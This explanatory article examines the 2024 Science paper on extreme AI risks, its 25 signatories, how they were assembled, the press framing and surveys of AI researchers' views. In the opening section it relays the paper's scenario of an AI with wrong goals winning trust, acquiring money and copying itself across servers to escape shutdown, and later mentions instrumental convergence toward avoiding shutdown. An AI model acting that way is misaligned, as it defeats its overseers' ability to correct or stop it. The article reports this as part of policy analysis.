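# Who signed the 2024 Science paper on extreme AI risks, and how its author list was read

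## What is the Science paper, and who signed it?

In May 2024 the American journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), a four-page opinion article about what governments and companies should do before AI systems become much more capable. Twenty-five people signed it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped found the branch of AI behind today's chatbots, are listed first. Later names include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, four academics at Chinese institutions, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died shortly before publication. The article reports no new experiment, so its credibility depends on its argument and, for many readers, on who signed it.

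By "extreme" risks the paper means mass death, large-scale social breakdown, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, or harms on that scale. It argues that companies are racing to build generalist systems that match or beat people at most intellectual work, and that such systems could plausibly arrive within this decade or the next. People could then use them for crime, terrorism or mass manipulation. The systems could also cause harm without anyone misusing them, because nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. An AI with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers to escape shutdown. Preparation lags far behind. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. The paper calls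 for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and for governments to set up well-funded expert oversight bodies (the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, compared with $6.7 billion for the US Food and Drug Administration). Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, as used in aviation, that a system cannot cause harm. Strict rules would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capabilities, and governments should be ready to license or halt the development of the most capable systems.

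The article ran in the Policy Forum, the section of *Science* for pieces that argue for a policy and do not report new experiments. The journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, has told contributors that "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged", as quoted in *Engaging policy in science writing*, a study by Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts of all 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015. Many of these articles go through outside peer review, and Oxford's repository record of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) lists it as peer reviewed. Reviewers of such a piece can check its facts and reasoning, but they have no experimental result to test. Ruhl and colleagues also graded how far each article went into policy, and found that slightly under 27% made a definite proposal and specified who should act on it and what they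 should do. The 2024 paper does all of that, which would make it one of the more prescriptive Policy Forum articles.

### From 24 authors to 25

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) had released a first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, seven months earlier under 24 names. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, dates the release to 24 October 2023 (the preprint server arXiv lists the paper under 26 October). The release came about a week before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio told TIME that the paper was meant to help policymakers, the media and the general public.

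Journalists disagreed about what kind of document it was. TIME's reporter called it a paper by "24 AI experts", whereas The Next Web, in *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics* (2023), called it an open letter and its authors "signatories". Both labels are plausible. People who put their names to a research paper normally vouch for work they did, while those who sign a letter vouch for a text they agree with. A policy article with two dozen names on it could involve either, or a different mixture for each person.

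*Science* published the revised text online on 20 May 2024, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul, and printed it in the 24 May issue. Oxford's repository gives the acceptance date as 9 September 2023, which cannot be right because the article cites work from 2024. Scopus, a citation database, lists 232 citations of the article.

The two versions share much of their argument, including the demand for a third of research budgets. In 2023 the authors asked companies to make "if-then commitments" until regulation was in place. These are promises to take specific safety measures if a company's systems show specific dangerous capabilities. In 2024 they added safety cases, drew more heavily on the experience of other safety-critical industries, and judged the governments' record since Bletchley inadequate.

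Trevor Darrell, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, was added to the author list in sixth place, between Pieter Abbeel and Harari. The other 24 names stayed in the same order. There is no public record of why Darrell joined at that stage.

### The author list

The table follows the order in *Science*. The fields come mostly from Oxford's press release. The institutions are those in the 2023 version, except for Darrell, who was not on that version, and Sören Mindermann, who is listed under Oxford because the press release puts it first.

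| No. | Author | Field | Institution | Country of institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Mila and Université de Montréal | Canada |
| 2 | Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning | University of Toronto | Canada |
| 3 | Andrew Yao | Theory of computation | Tsinghua University | China |
| 4 | Dawn Song | AI security and privacy | UC Berkeley | US |
| 5 | Pieter Abbeel | Reinforcement learning | UC Berkeley | US |
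| 6 | Trevor Darrell | Computer vision | UC Berkeley | US |
| 7 | Yuval Noah Harari | History | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Israel |
| 8 | Ya-Qin Zhang | Computer vision | Tsinghua University | China |
| 9 | Lan Xue | Public policy | Tsinghua University | China |
| 10 | Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Machine learning theory | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Israel |
| 11 | Gillian Hadfield | Law | University of Toronto | Canada |
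| 12 | Jeff Clune | Reinforcement learning | University of British Columbia | Canada |
| 13 | Tegan Maharaj | Machine learning | University of Toronto | Canada |
| 14 | Frank Hutter | Automated machine learning | University of Freiburg | Germany |
| 15 | Atılım Güneş Baydin | Machine learning | University of Oxford | UK |
| 16 | Sheila McIlraith | AI | University of Toronto | Canada |
| 17 | Qiqi Gao | Political science | East China University of Political Science and Law | China |
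| 18 | Ashwin Acharya | AI policy | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | US |
| 19 | David Krueger | AI safety | University of Cambridge | UK |
| 20 | Anca Dragan | Reinforcement learning | UC Berkeley | US |
| 21 | Philip Torr | Computer vision | University of Oxford | UK |
| 22 | Stuart Russell | AI | UC Berkeley | US |
| 23 | Daniel Kahneman | Psychology | Princeton University | US |
| 24 | Jan Brauner | AI safety | University of Oxford | UK |
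| 25 | Sören Mindermann | AI safety | University of Oxford | UK |

By first affiliation, seven authors are in the United States, six in Canada, five in the United Kingdom, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. This count places Mindermann in the United Kingdom, which is debatable. The 2023 version lists him at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and does not mention Oxford, while the 2024 press release lists Oxford first and Mila second. Counting him at Mila would give Canada seven, the same as the United States.

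Four universities account for 16 of the 25 names: Berkeley has five, Toronto and Oxford four each, and Tsinghua, in Beijing, three. All four Toronto authors, along with Clune in British Columbia, belong to the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to the institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). The three Tsinghua authors all have posts at that university's Institute for AI International Governance. Tsinghua's introduction to its Chinese translation of the paper describes Xue as the institute's head, Yao as the chair of its academic committee and Zhang as a member of that committee. At Berkeley, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell had already written a paper together in 2017, on whether an AI system would let people switch it off, and the 2023 version of the Science paper cites it. These ties don't count against the paper's argument,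 but they probably mean that fewer than 25 experts reached the same view independently.

Oxford's press office described the authors as hailing from "the US, China, EU, UK, and other AI powers". By workplace, the EU's contribution is Hutter, in Freiburg. Apart from the four in China, no author works at an institution in Asia east of Israel, and none works at one in Africa or Latin America. So although the release coincided with a summit in South Korea, the list had no Korean institution on it, and no Japanese or Indian one either. (Nationality would give a different map; these are counts of where people work.)

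The same press release describes the signatories as "twenty-five of the world's leading AI scientists", which is imprecise, because only 19 of them are computer scientists. The other six are Harari, Kahneman, Xue, Gao, Hadfield and Acharya. Acharya is the only author listed without a university. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a notice from the think tank IAPS, introduced him as one of its researchers. Xue, Gao, Hadfield and Acharya work on law or policy, which makes 16% of the list, or 20% if Kahneman counts because of his post in Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs. In the sample that Ruhl and colleagues studied, law or policy affiliations averaged between 31 and 39%, with the highest share among the articles that went furthest into policy. The Science paper calls for licensing and new regulators, but it had roughly half the usual proportion of policy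 specialists.

### The order of the names

The three Turing Award winners, Bengio, Hinton and Yao, are listed first, and the corresponding authors, Brauner and Mindermann, who take readers' questions, are listed last. This order can't be read by the convention of much laboratory science, where the first author did most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory. The 2023 version marks Brauner and Mindermann with an asterisk for "equal contribution" but doesn't describe what the other 22 did. Oxford's press office named the same two as the contacts for interviews. Brauner also presented the paper's case to British legislators in *How do we manage the risks from advanced AI systems* (Brauner, 2024), an article based on the paper in the magazine *Science in Parliament*.

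Fame explains the top of the author list better than the rest of it. Harari, surely among the best known of the 25 to the general public, is seventh. Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Kahneman, a Nobel laureate, are 22nd and 23rd, just ahead of the organisers. Places near the end may also have carried some honour, as they do in fields where senior people sign last, but that is a guess. Citations shorten long author lists to the first name, so the paper is known as "Bengio et al.", which is also how Oxford's repository names the copyright holder. Readers who see only the short citation won't see the names of the two people who organised the paper.

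### What the Turing Award rewards

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, calls the Turing Award its most prestigious award (ACM, 2025). It comes with $1 million and recognises contributions "of lasting and major technical importance to the computing field". People often compare it to a Nobel Prize. It rewards past technical results in any part of computing, not skill at forecasting or policy.

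Only two of the three winners on the list, Bengio and Hinton, won for the same work. ACM (2019) honoured them and Yann LeCun, who did not sign the paper, for their work on deep neural networks. These programs are built from many layers of simple units and learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between the units. The language models that the paper discusses are networks of this type, so Bengio and Hinton were writing about technology that grew out of their own inventions.

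Yao's prize came 18 years earlier, for the theory of computation, according to Tsinghua University's *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001). Researchers in that field study what computers can do in principle and what resources that takes. Yao worked on how to generate numbers that no efficient program can tell apart from random ones, and on how many bits two parties must exchange to work out an answer together. Cryptographers depend on such results, but the results have much less to do with how a neural network learns or how anyone might keep one under control. The phrase "three Turing Award winners" is therefore accurate, but only two of the three won for the technology at issue.

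## How was the group assembled, and what did its organisers want?

The paper's two organisers, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, were far less famous than the people at the top of its author list. Brauner was still a doctoral student at Oxford in autumn 2024, according to the biographical note under Brauner's article in *Science in Parliament*. Mindermann already had his doctorate from Oxford. According to his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, he is the scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 33 countries and international bodies, and works on it with Bengio. That work and his post at Mila make him the most obvious link to Bengio, the paper's first author.

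Neither organiser, nor any other author, seems to have said publicly who chose the names, how many people the organisers approached, or who refused. If the organisers invited thirty people, twenty-four acceptances would suggest that leading academics broadly shared the paper's view, but if they invited three hundred, it would suggest that they had found the ones who did. It's also unclear whether Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, declined to sign or was never invited.

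### What the authors said they were after

The plainest statement of motive is a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. Under a copy of the 2023 version by Bengio and colleagues, one of the co-authors explained what they found "cool" about the paper and why they had worked on it. (This was probably Brauner, whose account is called JanB and whom another reader in the thread points out as an author.) The comment gives three reasons:

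- Top academic AI researchers from both China and the West had written the paper together, "with no participation from industry".
- It was the first detailed explanation of society-wide risks from AI by "a group of highly credible experts".
- It was the first joint statement by experts on what governments and technology companies should do, "aside from pausing AI".

Every one of these reasons involves who the authors were, so at least this co-author saw the names as a large part of the paper's purpose. But this is one person's account, written after the release for a sympathetic audience, and the co-author could have been pleased with the author list without having planned it that way.

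The remark about industry is easier to understand alongside the two big AI statements that came before it, both of which TIME's reporter described. In March 2023 tens of thousands of people, including Elon Musk, Bengio and Russell, signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May more than 500 academics and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The non-profit Center for AI Safety organised it. No head of a leading AI lab signed the October paper, although several of its authors held other company posts.

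There was a practical reason not to have the chief executive of a big AI company as a co-author. The paper asks governments to be ready to license the most capable systems, and some developers and commentators had objected that licensing favours large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", because the burden would fall only on the companies building the largest models. He worried instead that companies might influence the rules and weaken them. Russell called the idea that big AI companies were cynically using regulation to shut out small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". Such a co-author would have made the objection harder to answer. Russell also said that the authors had wanted to present clear thinking on AI safety, "reasonably free of influence from vested interests".

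### Old proposals, new names

TIME's reporter wrote that the recommendations "do not break new ground". The co-authors were endorsing what AI policy researchers worried about extreme risks already thought. The proposals closely matched the most popular ones in a May 2023 survey of experts, probably the one by Jonas Schuett and colleagues that the paper cites. The co-author on LessWrong evidently didn't mind this verdict, and recommended the TIME article as useful background.

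If the proposals were already in circulation, then what the paper added was a clear exposition and a set of people willing to stand behind it. Russell described it in much the same way. Governments had understood that the risks were real, he told TIME, and were asking the AI community "What is to be done?" The paper was an answer. Someone answering that question has less need of an original idea than of enough standing to be believed. (The verdict applies to the 2023 version. The 2024 revision took up more recent work, for example on safety cases.)

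Bengio and colleagues placed the paper in the same sequence of statements. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they cite the one-sentence statement from May 2023 as evidence that researchers have warned of extreme risks, then write that there is still "a lack of consensus" about how to manage them. They also call their text a "short consensus paper". These descriptions are compatible only if "consensus" in the second means agreement among the authors, which any jointly signed paper has. The abstract that JanB posted from *Science* no longer includes the phrase "short consensus paper", though Oxford's press office kept it.

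### How the wording affected who would sign

Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Covariant, signed this paper but not the earlier open letters. He told TIME that the paper's cautiously optimistic tone fitted his view better than the more alarming tone of the letters. "If we do things right", he said, "we can be very optimistic about the future", adding that there was a lot to get right. TIME's reporter did not say whether anyone had asked him to sign the earlier letters.

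Bengio and colleagues warned in 2023 that unchecked AI development could end in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity", which is at least as grim as the sentence from May. But they also wrote that AI could help to cure diseases and raise living standards, and closed by saying that a responsible path exists. They wanted governments to be able to pause a system that showed worrying capabilities, but did not ask them to pause the whole field at once. A longer text is normally harder to sign, since each added sentence is something else to disagree with. For Abbeel, the extra length seems to have helped because it left room for the hopeful part.

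Other passages may have broadened the paper's support in the same way. In 2023, researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, were quarrelling with those who worry about future catastrophes. The authors wrote that this was "not a question of either/or". Nearby, they cited a magazine article that Brauner had co-written that August, which argued that talk of doomsday risks should not crowd out present harms. Their budget request covers "safety and ethical use", so a researcher who cares mostly about fairness could support it too. It is not on record whether the organisers chose these words to win signatures, but the words could have had that effect either way.

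The University of Oxford sent out individual quotations with the *Science* paper, and they show that its signatories had different priorities. Philip Torr expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the downsides if people tread carefully, and named its use by governments and companies to control society as one of the biggest immediate risks. Jeff Clune thought a breakthrough towards rapidly self-improving AI could come in any month. Frank Hutter wanted more AI research, not less, and a low barrier to entry for academics working on less capable open-source systems. Sheila McIlraith wanted countries to agree on restrictions, as they have for nuclear and biological weapons. The article covers a concern of each, mentioning surveillance, explosive progress, protection for low-risk academic research and international agreements. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that they supported the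 recommendations, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how likely a catastrophe is or what form it would take.

### The Ditchley Park meeting

In October 2023, the month the paper's first version came out, Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all co-wrote the paper, convened the meeting. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, organised it with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the foundation that runs the house. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists three aims: to build a shared understanding of the risks, to inform talks between governments, and to prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, up to human extinction. The meeting led to a joint statement, which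 the organisers published in English and Chinese. The text is in the Center's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). A second meeting followed in Beijing.

The Ditchley statement and the paper make nearly the same request about money. At Ditchley the signatories asked leading AI developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The authors of the paper wanted their third for the broader purpose of safety and ethical use. They also called this amount comparable to spending on AI capabilities, a comparison that the Ditchley signatories did not make. (The comparison is a little generous. If a third goes to safety, two thirds remain, so the sums match only if half of the remainder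 goes to something other than capabilities.)

The Ditchley text is tougher on regulation in places. Its signatories wanted governments to define red lines and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including every copy of it. They also wanted developers to show regulators, before deployment, that their systems would stay within those lines. The 2023 version of the paper doesn't include this burden of proof, but the 2024 version does, in its passage on safety cases. The idea may have come from Ditchley, but the passage also cites a March 2024 paper on safety cases that David Krueger, one of the 25, co-wrote.

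The Ditchley signatures are only partial evidence that the organisers found their Chinese co-authors through this meeting. Nineteen people signed the statement, and six of them are on the paper: the four conveners, Gillian Hadfield and Dawn Song. That is a large overlap for two documents released a week apart, and it shows that Bengio and Russell were in direct contact with Yao and Zhang at the time. But Xue and Gao, the other two Chinese authors, did not sign at Ditchley, and neither did Brauner or Mindermann. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI signed the statement but are not on the paper.

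A draft of the paper, or at least its bibliography, probably existed some weeks before the October meeting at Ditchley, which makes it unlikely that the paper simply grew out of the meeting. At least nine of the web pages that Bengio and colleagues cite have an access date of 15 September 2023, and all nine are also in the first version's reference list. The conveners' contacts could still have helped, since they must have been in touch before October to plan the meeting. Ditchley is a plausible route to two of the four Chinese authors, though nothing in the record proves that the organisers used it. Xue could have joined through Tsinghua's AI governance institute, where all three Tsinghua authors have posts. Gao, who works at a law university in Shanghai, has no visible connection to either the meeting or the institute.

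Judging by the *Science* paper's bibliography, many of its Western authors had already worked together. Bengio and Hadfield helped write a July 2023 paper on international institutions for AI. Krueger had written with Tegan Maharaj on the harms of increasingly independent AI systems, and with Anca Dragan on the limits of training AI through human feedback. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell had published their joint paper in 2017. People who organise a policy article usually start with colleagues, who suggest other colleagues. That would account for much of the list without any grand design, though this is a guess.

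### What the other authors did

In an article for British legislators, Brauner wrote that he had worked on the paper "alongside 22 world-leading" scientists and governance experts, though he had 24 co-authors on the *Science* version. The 2023 version had 24 authors, or 22 without Brauner and Mindermann. He seems to have counted the two of them as organisers, separate from the experts, and not to have updated the number when Trevor Darrell joined.

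There are a few signs that the experts, or at least their work, shaped the text between the two versions. The authors added citations to two articles that Xue had co-written on agile governance, to support a sentence about laws that go out of date quickly. That sentence had no citation in 2023. The additions could mean that Xue commented on the draft, or only that the organisers had read his work.

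The organisers seem to have handled the last stage themselves. A reader commenting on JanB's post of the *Science* paper on the Alignment Forum, a site closely linked to LessWrong, asked about the inclusion of Kahneman, who had died before publication. Someone replying for the authors said that, if they remembered right, none of the other authors had approved the final edits in a further round either. This isn't unusual for a paper with 25 authors, but it suggests that most of them approved a nearly finished text and left the rest to two people.

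### The press release and the summits

When the paper came out in *Science*, the University of Oxford's press office gave journalists a list of 17 "notable co-authors". The table groups them by what the press office considered notable about them.

| Reason given | Authors |
|---|---|
| Most cited in their field | Hinton, Song, Kahneman |
| Major prize | Yao, Kahneman |
| Wrote a standard textbook | Russell, Shalev-Shwartz |
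| Influence as a public intellectual | Harari |
| Leading legal scholar or social scientist | Xue, Gao, Hadfield |
| Renown in a branch of AI | Abbeel, Clune, Dragan, Song, Darrell, Torr, Zhang, Hutter |

The list ends with "several researchers in AI safety", whom it doesn't name. They specialise in the paper's subject, but the press office evidently thought their names would mean little to journalists. Citations, prizes and textbooks measure general standing, and hardly anything on the list concerns knowledge of AI risk. Press officers usually write this way, so the list shows how the university promoted the authors and not necessarily how anyone chose them. But Brauner and Mindermann were the interview contacts, so they probably saw or supplied the list.

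The release does not name Bengio, the first author. The press office promised "Nobel laureates" in the plural, although Kahneman was the only one at the time (Hinton won his Nobel Prize that October). A quotation about spaceflight, nuclear weapons and the internet having once been science fiction is attributed to Clune in the release of 20 May and to Brauner in the version that the University of Oxford published a day later. One of the attributions may be a mistake, or the organisers may have drafted lines for their co-authors to approve, which is common in publicity work.

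The press office also claimed that "such a large and international group of experts" had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers. This is true only in a narrow sense. The same people, without Darrell, had published most of the same priorities seven months earlier, and the 19 signatories from Ditchley had done something similar a week after that. Far more people had signed the statement of May 2023, but it proposed no policies.

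Both releases came just before a summit, and the authors were open about the connection. They released the first version with a separate policy supplement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI quoted in its announcement, including its description of the authors as experts "from the US, China, EU, UK, and other countries". So the group's international make-up was part of its pitch to governments from the start. The Ditchley group published its own statement in the same short period.

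*Science* put the final version online the day before the Seoul summit, ahead of the printed issue. That suggests somebody wanted the paper out in time, though neither the journal nor the organisers have said so. In Oxford's release, Torr said that the world had agreed at the last summit that it needed action, and that it was now time to move from "vague proposals to concrete commitments". The Vector Institute in Toronto announced the paper as timely advice for the leaders gathering in South Korea. Its chief executive, Tony Gaffney, was on his way to a forum there and said that the paper's recommendations would be discussed.

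## How far do the prize-winners and AI professors speak for their field?

Supporters of the *Science* paper claimed that its author list shows a consensus among experts and that the authors are independent of the companies they want governments to regulate. The list supports both claims less than it seems to, though neither is plainly false.

### What 25 signatures can establish

Bengio and colleagues called their text a "short consensus paper", and their specialisms partly support that description. Most of the 19 computer scientists became known for work in subfields other than AI safety, such as computer vision, reinforcement learning, security and the theory of computation, so worry about extreme risks had evidently spread beyond the people who specialise in them.

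But a list like this can't show how far the worry had spread. Suppose there are 500 eminent AI researchers and the organisers need 25 signatories. If 90% of the researchers agree with the paper, the organisers have 450 to choose from, and if only 10% agree, they still have 50. They can fill the list either way, so a reader who sees only the finished list can't tell whether 90% or 10% agreed. This selection effect arises when organisers pick people because they already agree.

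A random sample would be far more informative than hand-picked names, because organisers who choose the names get unanimity whether 90% of the field agrees or only half. In a random draw of 25 names from the whole field, the chance that all 25 agree is about 7% if 90% of the field agrees (0.9^25), and about 3 in 100 million if half does. Unanimity would therefore be more than two million times as likely in the first case.

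The number of people who refused to sign would be only limited evidence of how much of the field agreed, because the organisers already had some idea of researchers' views. If they had sent invitations without any such knowledge, they would have needed about 28 to fill the author list in a field with 90% agreement, and about 250 in a field with 10%. But Bengio, Hinton and Russell had all signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, as TIME pointed out, and several other authors had published on the dangers of AI. If the organisers knew their colleagues well enough that four in five of the people they approached agreed, about 31 invitations would have been enough, even if most of the field disagreed. Abbeel hadn't signed the earlier letters, which is a small piece of evidence that the organisers looked beyond people whose views they already knew.

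The author list shows that serious researchers hold the view. This was worth showing in 2023 because one of the main criticisms of the AI safety movement had been that few modern machine-learning experts endorsed it, according to *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a LessWrong essay from that year. Nobody can fairly say that about a paper with Bengio and Hinton at the top. The list gives anyone who dismissed extreme AI risk as science fiction good reason to reconsider, but it doesn't show what most AI researchers think.

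### LeCun and Ng

Yann LeCun, the third winner of Bengio and Hinton's Turing Award, disagreed with both of them in public. A week after the 2023 version came out, VentureBeat reported on an argument that was running between the three of them and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He thought that some technology leaders were sincerely worried about existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival, but that they were wrong and exaggerated it. In his view they mistakenly believed that superhuman AI was "just around the corner" and would have all the characteristics of current language models. (He was talking about company leaders, not about the authors of the paper.)

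Ng had been harsher, telling the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring in strict regulation and shut down competition. LeCun pointedly said he had not used the word "lying". Hinton fits Ng's theory poorly, because he had left Google that May to speak freely.

Ng (2023) had sounded less certain in *Existential Risk?*, a June 2023 letter to readers of his newsletter. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause human extinction, but that he respected Bengio and Hinton, felt a duty to keep an open mind, and planned to talk to people who might explain the danger to him. He remained unconvinced, and by the end of October he was writing that his greatest fear for AI was that "overhyped risks" would lead to rules that suppress open-source software and crush innovation.

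The disagreement with the paper is mainly over how soon AI might become uncontrollable and whether governments should license the most capable systems. Ng accepts in his letter that AI brings bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentrated power, and the paper warns of several of the same things. But he and the paper's authors want opposite things on licensing, so nobody can describe the paper's recommendations as the agreed position of AI's best-known scientists.

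### Does building deep learning make someone an authority on its risks?

Of the three people who won a prize for the same work, two think it could end in catastrophe and the third doesn't. All three understand neural networks about as well as anyone, so technical knowledge alone can't settle the question.

The LessWrong essay on the three pioneers gives arguments both for and against deferring to them. One argument for deferring is that they were right about neural networks when most of the field was wrong. Early in the pioneers' careers, most AI researchers preferred symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules. The three kept working on neural networks anyway, including through a dry period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. People who were right about an unpopular approach deserve some credit for judgement.

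However, the essay's author suspects that the pioneers bet on neural networks partly for the wrong reason, which was that the networks resemble the brain. One reader objected that the pioneers copied the brain because it is so capable, and ended up with capable systems, which seems like a good reason. The pioneers had also written few of the most important recent papers, so the people building the latest models knew more about the details. And like almost everyone else, they had failed to predict how fast AI would improve in the preceding three to five years. The essay's conclusion seems about right. The pioneers deserve more weight than most sources, but any individual expert deserves less weight here than in most subjects, because nobody can forecast advanced AI as reliably as physicists could predict the power of an atomic bomb.

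The expertise also bears on some parts of the argument more than others. Deep-learning researchers are well placed to judge whether neural networks will keep improving, and Hinton's alarm seems to have started with that question. In the discussion under the essay, its author cites an interview in which Hinton traced his concern to a project on brain-like learning methods. He had realised that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, would work better than anything modelled on the brain. Deep-learning researchers can also judge how reliably training gives a system the goals its developers intend. But laboratory experience is a much poorer guide to whether a system with the wrong goals could outwit a government, and no guide at all to whether licensing would work.

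Newer inventors don't all agree with the older ones either. Aidan Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, O'Brien (2023) quoted him as saying the fearmongering was "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Gomez ran a company that sold such systems, so he had a commercial reason to want people calm.

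Many AI experts have never studied the main arguments about loss of control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. Sixty-three per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or it may be that only people who are already worried bother to study them. Field's data can't separate these explanations. The safety researchers in the survey knew slightly less than the other respondents about practical machine learning.

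### What surveys of AI researchers found

Ng's letter cites the computer scientist Chris Manning's view that AI has a "large, quiet majority" who are busy building useful software and don't share the fears of a loud minority. Surveys can partly test this, because they at least invite people regardless of their opinions.

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey from 5 to 24 October 2023, closing it on the day the first version of the paper came out. Brauner, one of the paper's organisers, co-wrote the survey report. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and 2,778 took part, or roughly 14%. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports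 that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high figures.

The same 2026 study illustrates a selection effect. Its authors put a slightly reworded version of the question to the audience at a Harvard University event on AI existential risk. Before the event, the audience's median answer was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. The change of wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but its authors also point to the audience's having chosen to come. The problem is worse with an author list, because the organisers choose whom to ask and those people then choose whether to sign.

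Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and that it asked about several topics in more than one way. It found that the wording affected the answers, and says so in its reports. The survey's 5% figure is therefore a rough sign that the typical respondent didn't dismiss the risk, not a precise forecast.

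Refusals like Dietterich's matter because so few people responded. According to Field, roughly 40% of AI Impacts respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share in the field would be about 18%. Nobody knows whether the bias was that large, or even whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

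A larger and more recent survey seems to support Manning. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024, soon after *Science* published the paper. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire; about 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of those who answered named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and make it more extreme than opinion among researchers.

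They have a point, but their question asked only for each person's top worry. Someone can believe AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and still worry most about losing a job. Another 4% named alignment and control, one of the *Science* paper's central subjects, and "malicious use" presumably includes some of the criminal and terrorist uses the paper warns about. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam also cautions that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". As the team's main coder, Karanam read thousands of the answers and sorted them by topic.

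Field's survey covered catastrophic risks more directly but had far fewer respondents (111 replies to 1,090 emails, or 10%). Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks, while 43% agreed that the risks are "generally overstated". The two figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, but a list of signatories or dissenters wouldn't show that someone held both. Safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme in that field, made up about 9% of the sample and rejected the "overstated" claim much more firmly than the rest.

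Other surveys found similarly mixed views. O'Donovan and colleagues describe one in which Luye Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by attitude. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite the Pew Research Center, which found that AI experts shared the American public's wish for more regulation.

So in 2023 and 2024 most AI researchers probably thought that extreme risks deserved some attention, but few considered them their main worry. The people who signed the *Science* paper were almost certainly more worried than their typical colleague. How many colleagues would have backed the paper's proposals is unknown, since none of these results covers licensing or the one-third budget.

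Opinion may have moved towards the authors since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable kind. That goes further than the *Science* paper, which did not ask for a general slowdown. Some warnings have also become more urgent. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Even if the field does come to share the authors' view, that wouldn't make them representative of it at the time they signed.

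### Researchers who study present harms

Ng's letter also cites the linguist Emily Bender, who calls talk of AI doom a distraction from real harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. Many AI researchers share at least some of these priorities. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, bias alone drew more answers (4.5%) than existential risk (3.4%), and women were about twice as likely as men to name bias.

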